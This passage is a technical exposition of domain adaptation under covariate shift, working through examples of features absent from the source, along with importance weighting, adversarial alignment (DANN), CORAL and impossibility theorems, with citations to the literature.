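These figures use the expected values of the training sample's variances, not the actual values. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, this makes the figures about 3% too low at n = 100.

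### The ratio of target variance to source variance

The same calculation works for any number of features if the two domains share their principal directions. Let direction i have variance s_i in the source and t_i in the target, and let the noise have variance σ². Least squares estimates the weight along that direction with a variance of about σ²/(n s_i), and the target multiplies the squared error by t_i. The total cost is

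(σ²/n) × (t_1/s_1 + t_2/s_2 + …).

In *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, Lei, Hu and Lee (2021) derive this sum as the limit on what any estimator linear in the labels can guarantee when the true weights may be arbitrarily large. In the example, the ratios are 1/1 and 4/0.01, which sum to 401.

Within the source domain, the ratio of target to source variance is 1 in every direction, so each direction adds σ²/n to the expected prediction error, however little it varies. A feature that hardly varies is poorly estimated, but source predictions hardly depend on it. The poor estimate adds more error only when the feature varies more than it did in the source.

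In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) extend the result to models with more features than training examples, which can fit every training label exactly, including its noise. They prove that when the two domains share principal directions, each direction's contribution to the variance again scales with t_i/s_i. They call a shift malignant if the excess risk is higher on the target than on the source, and beneficial if it is lower. A shift is clearly beneficial for the variance when every ratio is at most 1 and some are below 1, because predictions on the target then depend less on the badly estimated weights.

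They tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Blurring the test images, which reduces the variance of the pixels, raised accuracy above its level on the original images. Accuracy fell when they added random noise, which increases the variance in directions that varied little in training. The photographs do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the pattern seems to hold somewhat more widely than the proof does.

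If some ratios rise and others fall, whether the shift is beneficial or malignant depends on the number of minor directions. Suppose the target doubles the variance of the few leading directions and cuts that of the many minor ones to a tenth. With a moderate number of minor directions, the shift is beneficial, because they contribute a lot to the variance part of the error, and reducing that contribution outweighs the harm from the leading directions. With a very large number, the same shift is malignant, because each minor weight contributes so little error that the change in error depends mostly on the leading directions.

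For a direction whose weight the model leaves near zero, Mallinar and colleagues' lower bound on the bias contains the target variance multiplied by the square of the true weight. In the two-feature example, this product is 4 × 1² = 4, which is the error that the unused feature adds at s = 0. The product doesn't depend on the sample size n, although in their setting more data can move a direction out of this group.

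### How much a better estimator can recover

Ridge regression reduced the target risk from 4.01 to 2.01. Lei and colleagues give two answers to whether another estimator could do better, depending on what one wants to optimise. If the true weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and the same variance in every direction, ridge regression has the lowest average target risk of all estimators that are linear in the labels. The best penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights, which matches the penalty in the example, where both equal 1. This penalty does not depend on the target variances.

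They do matter for the worst case. Suppose we know only that the squares of the two weights add up to at most 2. For n = 100 and s = 0.01, Lei and colleagues' formula multiplies the least squares estimate of w1 by about 0.33 and that of w2 by about 0.67. This makes the model less accurate on x1, which varies less in the target, but keeps more of the estimate for x2. The target excess risk is then at most 2.67, whereas with ridge regression it can reach 3.01. But for the actual weights of 1 and 1, the formula gives a higher risk than ridge regression, 2.67 compared with 2.01.

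Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, remove the restriction to linear estimators. They prove that a linear transformation of the source estimate achieves the best possible worst-case risk, up to constant factors. The transformation can be computed by convex optimisation given the covariance matrices of both domains, and estimating the target's requires only unlabelled data. Their matching upper and lower bounds assume some source variance in every direction, but the lower bound also holds without this assumption, and at s = 0 it stays above a positive constant for any n.

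Suppose w2 is 1 in one possible world and −1 in another. With s = 0, both worlds produce the same source data, so any estimator returns the same weight c in both. The losses are 4(c − 1)² and 4(c + 1)², and at least one of them is 4 or more. Setting c = 0 minimizes the larger loss. If w2 is as likely to be positive as negative, it also minimizes the average loss. The zero weight that weight decay produces is therefore only a guess, though a sensible one when nothing else is known about the feature.

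Liu, Zhang and colleagues also examine SGD, which needs no knowledge of the target. It learns the high-variance source directions and leaves the weights on the others close to zero. This is nearly optimal for a broad class of shifts, but it can produce misleading learning curves. In one of their examples, the source variance of the i-th principal direction falls off as a power of i, say 1/i², while the first ten directions have equal variance in the target. The source risk falls steadily throughout, but the target risk barely improves until there are about 10³ = 1,000 source examples (ignoring constants and logarithms), after which it drops.

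### The same example with two classes

In a classification version, the label is the sign of x1 + x2, with no noise. If x2 is always 0 in the source, the sign of x1 always gives the correct label there, and a linear classifier that starts from zero weights learns exactly this rule. If w2 instead starts at a small random value, it keeps that value while w1 keeps growing, because no finite w1 minimises the logistic loss on these data. The starting value of w2 therefore matters less and less as training continues.

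In the target, let x1 and x2 be independent Gaussian variables with variances 1 and 4. Write x2 as 2z, where z has variance 1. A plot of x1 against z is then a round cloud, with the same share of points in every direction from the centre. The learned boundary is the line x1 = 0 and the correct one is x1 + 2z = 0. The angle between them is arctan 2, or about 63.4°. The two rules disagree in a pair of opposite wedges of that angle, which contain

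2 × 63.4° / 360° = 35.2%

of the points. The error rate rises from 0% in the source to 35.2% in the target.

If the target standard deviation of x2 is r times that of x1, the angle is arctan r. The error is 3.2% for r = 0.1 and 25% for r = 1, and it approaches 50% as r grows.

### Why this is more than noise

Label noise cannot explain these errors, because excess risk excludes it and the classification example has none. Estimation noise is the variation between models trained on different random samples. It accounts for most of the least squares excess risk at s = 0.01 but none of the classifier's 35.2%.

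Averaging ten models, each trained on a separate source sample, reduces the target error at s = 0.01 but not at s = 0. At s = 0.01 and n = 100, the ten least squares estimates err in different directions, so averaging them reduces the target error from about 4.01 to 0.40. At s = 0, all ten models give x2 a weight of 0, so their average still has an error of about 4. In the classification example, all ten would make the same mistakes whenever x2 has the opposite sign to x1 and is larger in magnitude. More source data would not correct these mistakes either.

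Validation on held-out source data does not reveal the problem either, since the classifier scores 100% on it. In the regression with s = 0 and n = 100, the expected loss on source data is 1.01, and no predictor could get below 1. Even at s = 0.01, choosing ridge regression over least squares improves the source risk by only about 0.005, but improves the target risk by about 2. For this reason, Shah and colleagues warn that high accuracy on large and varied validation sets can give a false sense of security.

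The model's confidence also gives no warning, because it depends only on x1. A target input with x1 = 3 and x2 = −8 gets the same confident positive answer as one with x1 = 3 and x2 = 0. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues scrambled all the complex features, their networks' outputs stayed essentially the same. They point out that methods that look for distribution shift in a model's outputs could fail for this reason.

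The failure also does not come from the limits of linear models, because weights of 1 and 1 are available to the same learning procedure and make no avoidable errors in the target. These weights do as well on every source measure as the ones training returned, which fail in the target. This is a failure of generalisation, although the algorithm is hardly at fault, since the source did not contain the information needed to choose the better weights.

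When s is small but positive, part of the error comes from estimation noise. Ridge's error on x2 is 4/(1 + ns), of which a share of 1/(1 + ns) is systematic and the rest is random. At s = 0, all of it is systematic. At s = 0.01, the systematic share is half when n = 100 and about 1% when n = 10,000. In the earlier case where about two of 2,000 book reviews contain "a breeze", ns is about 2, so about a third of the error would be systematic, given the same penalty, noise and true weight.

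The product ns is therefore more informative than whether a feature ever varies in the source. A developer can compute it from the source inputs alone, but how much a low value harms performance in the target depends on the feature's weight and on how much the feature varies there.

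## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal

In the classification example, the source-trained model gave x2 a weight of zero, and no amount of source data would have changed that. A developer who also has unlabelled target inputs can estimate that x2 has a variance of 4 in the target, and so see that the model ignores a feature that varies more than the one it uses. These inputs may also help the developer set the weight on x2, depending on how x2 relates to x1 in the target and what the developer is willing to assume about the labels.

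### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the label is the sign of x1 + x2 in one world and the sign of x1 − x2 in another, and the inputs have the same distributions in both. In the source domain, x2 is always 0, so both labels equal the sign of x1. In the target domain, x1 and x2 are independent Gaussian variables with variances 1 and 4. A method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data therefore gets the same data in both worlds and must return the same classifier.

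The two labels differ whenever x2 is larger in magnitude than x1. In the earlier plot of x1 against z = x2/2, these points fill a pair of opposite wedges, each 126.9° wide, which contain

2 × 126.9° / 360° = 70.5%

of the target inputs. On each of them, any answer is right in one world and wrong in the other. The error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 70.5%, and if both worlds are equally likely, no method averages below 35.2%.

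The source-trained rule, the sign of x1, has an error of 35.2% in each world, and adaptation cannot lower the average error across the two worlds. A method that uses the sign of x1 + x2 instead has an error of 0% in one world and 70.5% in the other. More data would not help, because this holds even with unlimited source labels and target inputs. In the regression example, weights of 1 and −1 on x2 likewise fit the same source data and target inputs, so the loss of at least 4 in one of the two worlds remains.

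Johansson and colleagues adapt a general principle from work on causal inference. If two hypotheses agree with the source distribution, the target inputs and every assumption made, but predict different labels in the target, then the target labels are not identifiable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees under covariate shift require either overlap between the domains or a known parametric form for the labelling rule. The example has a known form, since both boundaries are straight lines through the origin, but that form does not determine the sign of w2.

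### A problem in which unlabelled data help

In the two-cluster problem, the features are generated differently. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In both domains, x1 = 0.5y + noise. In the source, x2 = 0, while in the target, x2 = 2y + noise. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of +1 to the probability of −1, given the input. If a feature has unit variance and mean m for class +1 and −m for class −1, a value x adds 2mx to the log-odds. Here x1 adds x1 and x2 adds 4x2, so the log-odds in the target are x1 + 4x2. The same formula is correct in the source, where x2 is 0, so this is covariate shift.

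In the target, a rule that uses only x1 is wrong on 30.9% of inputs, a rule that uses only x2 is wrong on 2.3%, and the best rule, the sign of x1 + 4x2, is wrong on 2.0%. The source-trained model uses only x1, so its error in the target is 30.9%, the same as in the source, where no rule can do better. A developer watching for a drop in accuracy would see none, although the model's excess risk in the target is 28.9 percentage points.

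The target inputs form two overlapping clusters, centred at (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2), and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.4. If x2 were −2y + noise instead, the correlation would be −0.4. A sample of 100 unlabelled inputs is enough to estimate the sign reliably, because the covariance of 1 is then more than four standard errors from zero. We know from the source labels that a high x1 goes with +1, so a positive correlation suggests that a high x2 does too.

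The covariate shift assumption does not constrain the labels where x2 is not 0, so this inference relies on a further assumption. The three rows below give labelling rules that all fit the same source data and target inputs.

| Log-odds of +1 | Target error using x1 alone | Target error using x1 + 4x2 | Target inputs within 0.5 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 4x2 | 30.9% | 2.0% | 5% |
| x1 | 30.9% | 40% | 34% |
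| x1 − 4x2 | 66% | 96% | 8% |

If the log-odds are x1, the clusters are real but x2 has no effect on the label. A method that followed the clusters would raise the error from 30.9% to 40%. The cluster assumption, that each cluster belongs mostly to one class, excludes this case. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a formal version called probabilistic Lipschitzness. For every λ, it limits the share of inputs x for which some other input x′ has a label that differs by more than λ times the distance between them. If we take the more likely label at each input, labels on opposite sides of the boundary differ by 2, so for λ = 4 the limit applies to the share of inputs less than 0.5 from the boundary. That share is 34% when the log-odds are x1, because the boundary cuts through both clusters.

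The cluster assumption hardly distinguishes x1 + 4x2 from x1 − 4x2, because both boundaries run between the clusters, even though they give the clusters opposite labels. Under x1 − 4x2, a higher x1 still makes +1 more likely at any fixed value of x2, but most target inputs with a high x1 have the label −1 because they tend to have a high x2 too. Ruling out x1 − 4x2 requires the further assumption that, when x2 is ignored, x1 is related to the label in the same direction in the target as in the source.

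For kitchen reviews, the corresponding case is that people write "excellent" and "a breeze" together when they are unhappy with a product. We can dismiss this only because we know English. The unlabelled reviews are as consistent with it as with the reading in which those people are happy.

### Choosing between two redundant features

A feature can also vary freely in the source and leave the same ambiguity. In the quarter-squares example from Johansson and colleagues, the second feature determines the label, but a rule that uses only the first is just as accurate in the source and always wrong in the target. They use the example to examine an algorithm that keeps one of the two features and applies a threshold to it. The algorithm minimises the source error plus a measure of how much the kept feature's distribution differs between the two domains.

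Either feature allows zero source error, and neither changes its distribution between the domains, so the algorithm's objective is 0 for both choices. (The paper prints the rule "label 1 if above 0" for both features. On the first feature that rule would be wrong throughout the source, and the correct one is "label 1 if x1 is below 0".)

In this problem, a simple rule predicts every label correctly from a feature that has the same distribution in both domains. Johansson and colleagues point out that even this very strong condition is not enough for their algorithm or any other. The two rules give opposite answers on every target input, so if they are equally likely to be correct, the lowest possible average error is 50%.

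Unlabelled data show that the target consists of two squares that touch only at a corner. But the cluster assumption can't choose between the rules, because each rule gives a single label to each square. In the two-cluster problem, only one feature predicted the label in the source, so a learner could use it to work out how the other relates to the label. Here both features predict the label equally well in the source, but they give opposite labels in the target.

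### Which general conditions are enough

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could succeed under some broad condition on the two domains. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three candidates:

- covariate shift;
- similar input distributions, judged by how much probability the two domains give to the regions where two classifiers from a chosen family disagree;
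- a classifier in the family that has a low error in both domains.

If the source and target inputs are similarly distributed and a single classifier does well on both domains, then training on the source alone works. This follows from a bound that also motivates domain alignment. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Their proofs use two worlds, as above, and the simplest versions involve points on a line and classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

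Unless we assume that a good joint classifier exists, unlabelled target data may not determine the target labels, even when the inputs are similar and covariate shift holds. Suppose the source inputs are the odd multiples of a small spacing, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both domains, so the inputs count as similar. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The target labels might all be 0 or all be 1, and any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%.

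Now suppose a good joint classifier exists but the source and target inputs are not similar. For example, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1, in the gaps between source inputs. Each classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. If the target labels are all 1, a threshold of 1 makes no target errors and errs on 10% of the source. If they are all 0, a threshold of 0.85 makes no target errors and errs on 5% of the source. A good joint classifier exists in both cases, but we cannot tell which one it is from the labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Narrower intervals can make these source errors arbitrarily small.

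In both theorems, the distributions can be fixed in advance. Then, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the conditions and gives the algorithm a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Ben-David and colleagues add that the domains need not be disjoint. Giving each missing input a very small probability barely changes the examples, since a finite sample will rarely include that input.

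The example with x1 + x2 has covariate shift and a classifier that is perfect in both domains. The only condition it fails is that the inputs be similar across domains. The theorem for that case confirms that no general-purpose algorithm can make up for the difference in inputs. Because this is a worst-case result, it does not imply that adaptation fails on typical problems, and one algorithm may succeed on a labelling rule that defeats another.

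### When the domains overlap

An absent feature breaks overlap completely. Overlap would remove the difficulty if data were unlimited, because the source labels would determine the answer for every target input. But Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the amount of data required can be enormous.

Their assumptions are generous. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. The developer also knows that all target inputs have the same label, and only has to find out whether it is 0 or 1. One labelled target example would be enough. As Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) state the theorem in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the source and target samples together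 contain fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is less than one half.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source covers N inputs equally, and half have label 1 and half have label 0, with no pattern to the labels. The target covers only the inputs with one of these labels. The developer can tell which label only by finding an input that appears in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. As with shared birthdays in a group, a match becomes likely when the number of examples approaches the square root of N. With 50 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 26 million examples.

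This case is artificial because similar inputs have unrelated labels. Ben-David and Urner also proved a version in which the label function changes by at most λ per unit of distance. With d features, each between 0 and 1, (λ + 1)^d replaces N. For λ = 2 and 20 features, the minimum is still about 46,000 examples, and each further feature multiplies it by √3.

They also found that unlabelled target data can reduce the number of source labels needed. Suppose the classes are separated by a margin in the target, and the developer knows a limited family of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the target. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target inputs, and fits a classifier to the rest. The number of source labels it needs depends on the complexity of the family, not on the number of boxes. It does need a large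 unlabelled sample, but unlabelled data is usually much cheaper than labelled data.

This procedure does not help with a feature that is absent from the source. If x2 is 0 in every source example, it is also 0 in every example the procedure keeps. The guarantee does not apply either, since it requires the source to give enough probability to the regions where the target inputs lie.

### Measuring the remaining uncertainty

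Worst-case results do not distinguish a problem that is nearly solved from one that is far from solved. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines the weak modulus of transfer as the largest target error a classifier in a given family can have when its source error is at most some tolerance. In the x1 + x2 example, a linear classifier without a constant term has zero source error whenever its weight on x1 is positive, whatever its weight on x2. As the weight on x2 becomes more negative, the target error approaches 85.2%, so the weak modulus is 85.2% even at zero tolerance.

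Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measure an average instead. They begin with a prior probability for each combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule. The data then rule out some combinations and change the probabilities of the others. For a target input x, let ρ(y | x) be the total probability of the remaining rules that give it label y. The posterior target label uncertainty is

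U = E[−Σ ρ(y | x) log₂ ρ(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the labels and E is the average over target inputs. It is 0 bits if all the remaining rules agree on the target, and at most 1 bit if there are two labels. The best strategy is to give each input its more probable label, and the resulting error, e*, is the average probability of the other label.

If each of the two worlds has a prior probability of one half, the probabilities stay at one half after seeing the data, because the data are the same in both worlds. The uncertainty is 1 bit for the 70.5% of inputs on which the worlds disagree and 0 for the others, so the measure U is 0.705 bits. The lowest average error is half of 70.5%, which is again 35.2%.

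Dong and colleagues also prove that with two labels, no method can have an average error below U²/4 + e*². In the example, this gives a valid bound of 24.8%, well below the exact minimum of 35.2%. The formula requires e*, and anyone who knows e* already has a stronger bound. The uncertainty U is still a useful diagnostic, because a developer can estimate it from unlabelled target inputs once the prior is fixed.

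Now suppose the developer has outside reasons to think that x1 + x2 is correct with probability 90%. The uncertainty falls to 0.33 bits and the lowest average error to 7.0%, even though the data have not changed. If x1 − x2 is actually correct, the same strategy errs on 70.5% of inputs. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify these prior probabilities precisely.

One of the paper's examples shows that distance between domains is a poor guide to difficulty, because a farther target can be easier than a nearer one. The source inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, and every possible boundary is a straight line through the centre. If the target is the opposite quarter, the uncertainty U is 0, because any such line gives opposite points opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter and the source contains only one label, U is 0.72 bits and the lowest average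 error is 25%. (The paper gives U as 0.5 because it uses natural logarithms, although its bound requires bits.)

### What the added assumption has to supply

Another example from Dong and colleagues shows what a well-chosen assumption can do for an absent feature.

In this example, the horizontal coordinate is 0 throughout the source and 1 throughout the target, so the source labels do not determine its weight. The vertical coordinate ranges evenly from −1 to 1 in the source and from c − 1 to c + 1 in the target, where c is unknown. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the source labels determine which side is positive but not the slope. Dong and colleagues also assume that the line passes through the midpoint of the target inputs. The slope is then c, which the developer can estimate by averaging the vertical coordinates of unlabelled target inputs. With 100 of them, the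 resulting classifier mislabels about 2% of target inputs on average.

The low error depends on the boundary lying at the midpoint. If the boundary in the target domain were at c + 0.5 instead, the same procedure would mislabel about a quarter of the inputs, and the unlabelled data would look the same.

The two-cluster problem also relies on a link between x2 and x1. Its unlabelled data show that x2 rises with x1, and the assumptions about clusters and about x1 let us infer from this how x2 relates to the label. An unsupervised method that recovers a missing direction must therefore assume some connection between the new feature and familiar ones, unless it uses knowledge of the new feature from outside both data sets. In the x1 + x2 example, the features are independent in the target and the distribution of x2 is symmetric around 0. The unlabelled data then contain no relation to which such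 an assumption could apply, so the sign of w2 must come from another source.

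## Why reweighting and domain alignment can miss or delete the feature

In the two-cluster problem, x2 rises with x1 in the unlabelled target inputs. This is a useful hint about x2, but importance weighting cannot use it. Domain alignment, which is designed to make the two domains look alike, can even remove x2 from the model's inputs.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting trains on the source examples but gives more weight to those typical of the target. Suppose 20% of source patients and 60% of target patients are over 60. Each older source patient then gets an importance weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each younger one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Older patients now make up 60% of the weighted source data, as they do in the target.

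In general, the importance weight of an input is β(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), its density in the target divided by its density in the source. Under covariate shift, the weighted source loss has the same expected value as the target loss, because the source density cancels:

Σ p_s(x) × (p_t(x)/p_s(x)) × loss(x) = Σ p_t(x) × loss(x).

The developer estimates β from the source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs, often by training a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from each domain, a source input that it gives a 0.75 probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The developer then multiplies each source example's loss by its weight and trains as usual.

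The cancellation only works if the source density is above zero wherever the target density is. In the two-cluster problem, x2 is 0 for every source input and almost never exactly 0 for a target input. The ratio for a typical target input therefore divides by zero, and there is no matching source example to weight. The actual source examples should all get a weight of 0, because target inputs almost never have x2 = 0. Estimated weights are rarely exactly 0, but this makes no difference to w2, because weighting only rescales its gradient, which is already 0.

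Weighting can also fail if the feature varies a little in the source. Take a single Gaussian feature with the same mean in both domains, variance s in the source and variance t in the target. The average importance weight over source examples is 1, and the average squared weight is

∫ p_t(x)²/p_s(x) dx = s/√(t(2s − t)) if t < 2s.

The integrand is proportional to exp(−x²(1/t − 1/(2s))). If t is 2s or more, it does not shrink as x moves away from the mean, so the integral and the variance of the weights are infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri state the same condition using standard deviations in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. The variance is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.707 times the target's. In the earlier regression with s = 0.01 and t = 4, the target variance is 400 times the source variance, so the weights have infinite variance.

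When the variance of the weights is infinite, a few extreme examples dominate training. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10. Their formula implies that the most extreme of 1,000 source examples typically has about 900 times the weight of an example at the mean. In their two-dimensional experiment, the error fell quickly as the training set grew when the source clusters had 0.75 times the standard deviation of the target clusters, but at 0.3 times it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. Capping the weights keeps their variance finite but introduces bias, and they warn that it does not always improve performance.

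The regression does not need the weights anyway, because its linear model is correct. Ordinary least squares already estimates w2 correctly on average, so weighting would only add noise. Importance weighting is more useful when the model is too simple to fit both domains at once and must fit one at the expense of the other.

### The bound behind domain alignment

Domain alignment does not need the original inputs to overlap. It transforms them into a new representation in which the two domains have similar distributions. The usual justification is a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that for every classifier h in a chosen family,

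target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

The divergence d measures how differently the family behaves in the two domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

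The proof compares h with h*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their source disagreement rate by at most d/2, and their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the source error from source labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on target labels. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect source training to work. They regard a small λ as the relevant case for adaptation. Under that assumption, the obvious strategy is to look for a representation that makes the source labels easy to predict and the domains hard to tell apart.

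### Adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this strategy into a training procedure. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts: a feature extractor that computes the representation, a label predictor, and a domain classifier that guesses which domain an example came from. Each training step works as follows:

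1. The feature extractor processes a labelled source example and an unlabelled target example.
2. The label predictor guesses the source example's label, and the domain classifier guesses the domain of both examples.
3. The label predictor and the domain classifier each change their weights to reduce their own loss.
4. The feature extractor changes its weights to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss. A constant α sets how much the domain loss counts.

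The fourth step requires only a small addition to a standard network, a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features through unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

Ganin and colleagues tested this on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, with the same shape rotated by 35° as the target. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified part of the target, while a DANN of the same size classified every point in both domains correctly.

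### What adversarial training can do to the two-cluster problem

In the two-cluster problem, a domain classifier with a hidden layer can identify the domain of every example, because x2 is 0 only in the source. A linear classifier would do no better than chance, because both features average 0 in both domains. If the feature extractor drops x2, the classifier can no longer tell the domains apart, because x1 has the same distribution in each. The label loss doesn't penalize dropping x2, because x2 carries no signal in the source and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy there.

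The target error stays at 30.9%. The rule x1 + 4x2 has an error of 30.9% in the source and 2.0% in the target, so the best joint error with both features is about 0.33. Without x2, no rule can get below 30.9% error in either domain, and the best joint error rises to 0.62.

The developer sees only an improvement when x2 is removed. With both features, some pairs of linear classifiers disagree only in a narrow strip around x2 = 0, which contains every source input and almost no target inputs. This makes d/2 about 1, and the bound is 0.31 + 1 + 0.33 = 1.64. Without x2, the bound is 0.31 + 0 + 0.62 = 0.93. The sum of the first two terms, which the developer can measure, falls even further, from 1.31 to 0.31. Neither bound is much use as a guarantee, since one is above 1 and the other is close to it.

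Johansson and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Classifiers that use a representation are a subset of those that use the original inputs, so replacing the inputs with a representation can only lower the divergence and can only raise the best joint error. A method that minimises the source error and the divergence therefore need not minimise the bound.

The domains can also be aligned without dropping x2. The target errors in the table below are for a rule trained on the source.

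| Representation | Can a classifier tell the domains apart? | Source error | Target error | Best joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | perfectly | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.33 |
| x1 | no | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| x1 − 0.4x2 | barely | 30.9% | 61% | 0.92 |
| x1 + 4x2, rescaled | no | 30.9% | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| −(x1 + 4x2), rescaled | no | 30.9% | 98.0% | 0.71 |

The combination x1 − 0.4x2 equals x1 in the source. In the target, it has the same mean and variance as x1 in the source, and its distribution has nearly the same shape, but the classes have swapped sides, with class +1 averaging 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

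The last two rows need a more flexible network. It leaves x1 unchanged when x2 is 0, and otherwise computes x1 + 4x2 and rescales the result so that its distribution in the target matches that of x1 in the source. This solves the problem, but the distribution is symmetric around 0, so reversing the sign of the rescaled result gives an equally good match while making nearly every answer wrong. DANN's objective has the same value for the right version, the reversed version and x1 alone. Which one training finds depends on the architecture and the initial weights.

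Absent features are a particular problem for alignment because a feature that is always 0 in the source and varies in the target reveals the domain, whether or not it also predicts the label.

### Covariance matching

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, changes only the source data. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) describes it in four lines of code. The developer computes each domain's covariance matrix and adds 1 to every diagonal entry to keep the calculation stable. Multiplying the source inputs by the inverse square root of the source matrix "whitens" them, removing their correlations. Multiplying the result by the square root of the target matrix gives them approximately the target's correlations. The developer then trains a classifier on the transformed source inputs, with their original labels, and applies it to the target.

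CORAL leaves the target inputs unchanged, so it does not have to delete x2. In the two-cluster problem, CORAL without prior feature rescaling moves the source points from the line x2 = 0 to the line x2 = 0.17x1. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights then gives x2 about 0.17 times the weight of x1, and the target error falls from 30.9% to about 20%. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that does not add 1 to the diagonals. This version moves the source points onto the target's leading principal direction, which here is exactly the direction of x1 + 4x2, and the error falls to 2.0%.

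This works because CORAL uses the correlation between x1 and x2 in the target as information about the label. If the correct rule were x1 − 4x2, the same calculation would do worse than using x1 alone. In the earlier problem where the label is the sign of x1 + x2, the features are uncorrelated in the target, so the four-line version leaves x2 at 0 in every source example and the error stays at 35.2%.

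Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that transform both domains in the same way, which tend not to account for the differences between them, from methods that transform only one, which are meant to bridge those differences. A missing direction is one such difference, so a method that doesn't account for the differences will not recover it.

### Aligned domains with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment makes a solvable problem impossible. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every input correctly in both domains.

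Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, since both are then spread evenly from 0 to 1. But inputs above the midpoint now have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and inputs below it have the opposite labels. Any prediction at any point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. The lowest possible joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

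Here the representation keeps everything needed to predict the label within either domain but deletes information about which domain an input belongs to. In the two-cluster problem, dropping x2 deletes information about the label itself.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for cases where the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

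source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between label distributions − distance between representations)².

The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the distributions of the representations. With perfect alignment, the representation has the same distribution in both domains, so any classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both. Suppose half of the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are. A classifier that predicts "positive" 50% of the time is wrong on at least 40% of the target. Lowering that rate raises the minimum source error by at least as much as it lowers the minimum target error, so the two errors always add up to at least 40%. The general formula gives a lower bound of only about 7% here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. In their digit experiments, DANN's target accuracy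 peaked early and then declined while its source accuracy kept rising.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) partly solve this problem in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They estimate how common each class is in the target by comparing the classifier's confusion matrix on the source with how often it predicts each class in the target. They then reweight the source classes to match before aligning the domains. This improved DANN, especially when the class frequencies differed a lot. The reweighting matters because no representation can match both the overall distributions and the distributions within each class across domains when the class frequencies differ, as Luo and Ren (2024) prove under a mild condition in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*.

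Reweighting the classes does not help with x2. The classes are equally common in both domains of the two-cluster problem, so every class weight is 1. The feature x1 has the same distribution within each class in both domains, which is the condition that Tachet des Combes and colleagues require. Their theorem therefore applies to a representation that keeps x1 but discards x2, the best feature. It guarantees that the source and target errors add up to at most twice the larger of the two classes' error rates in the source, which is 2 × 30.9%, or about 0.62.

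### A bound based on support

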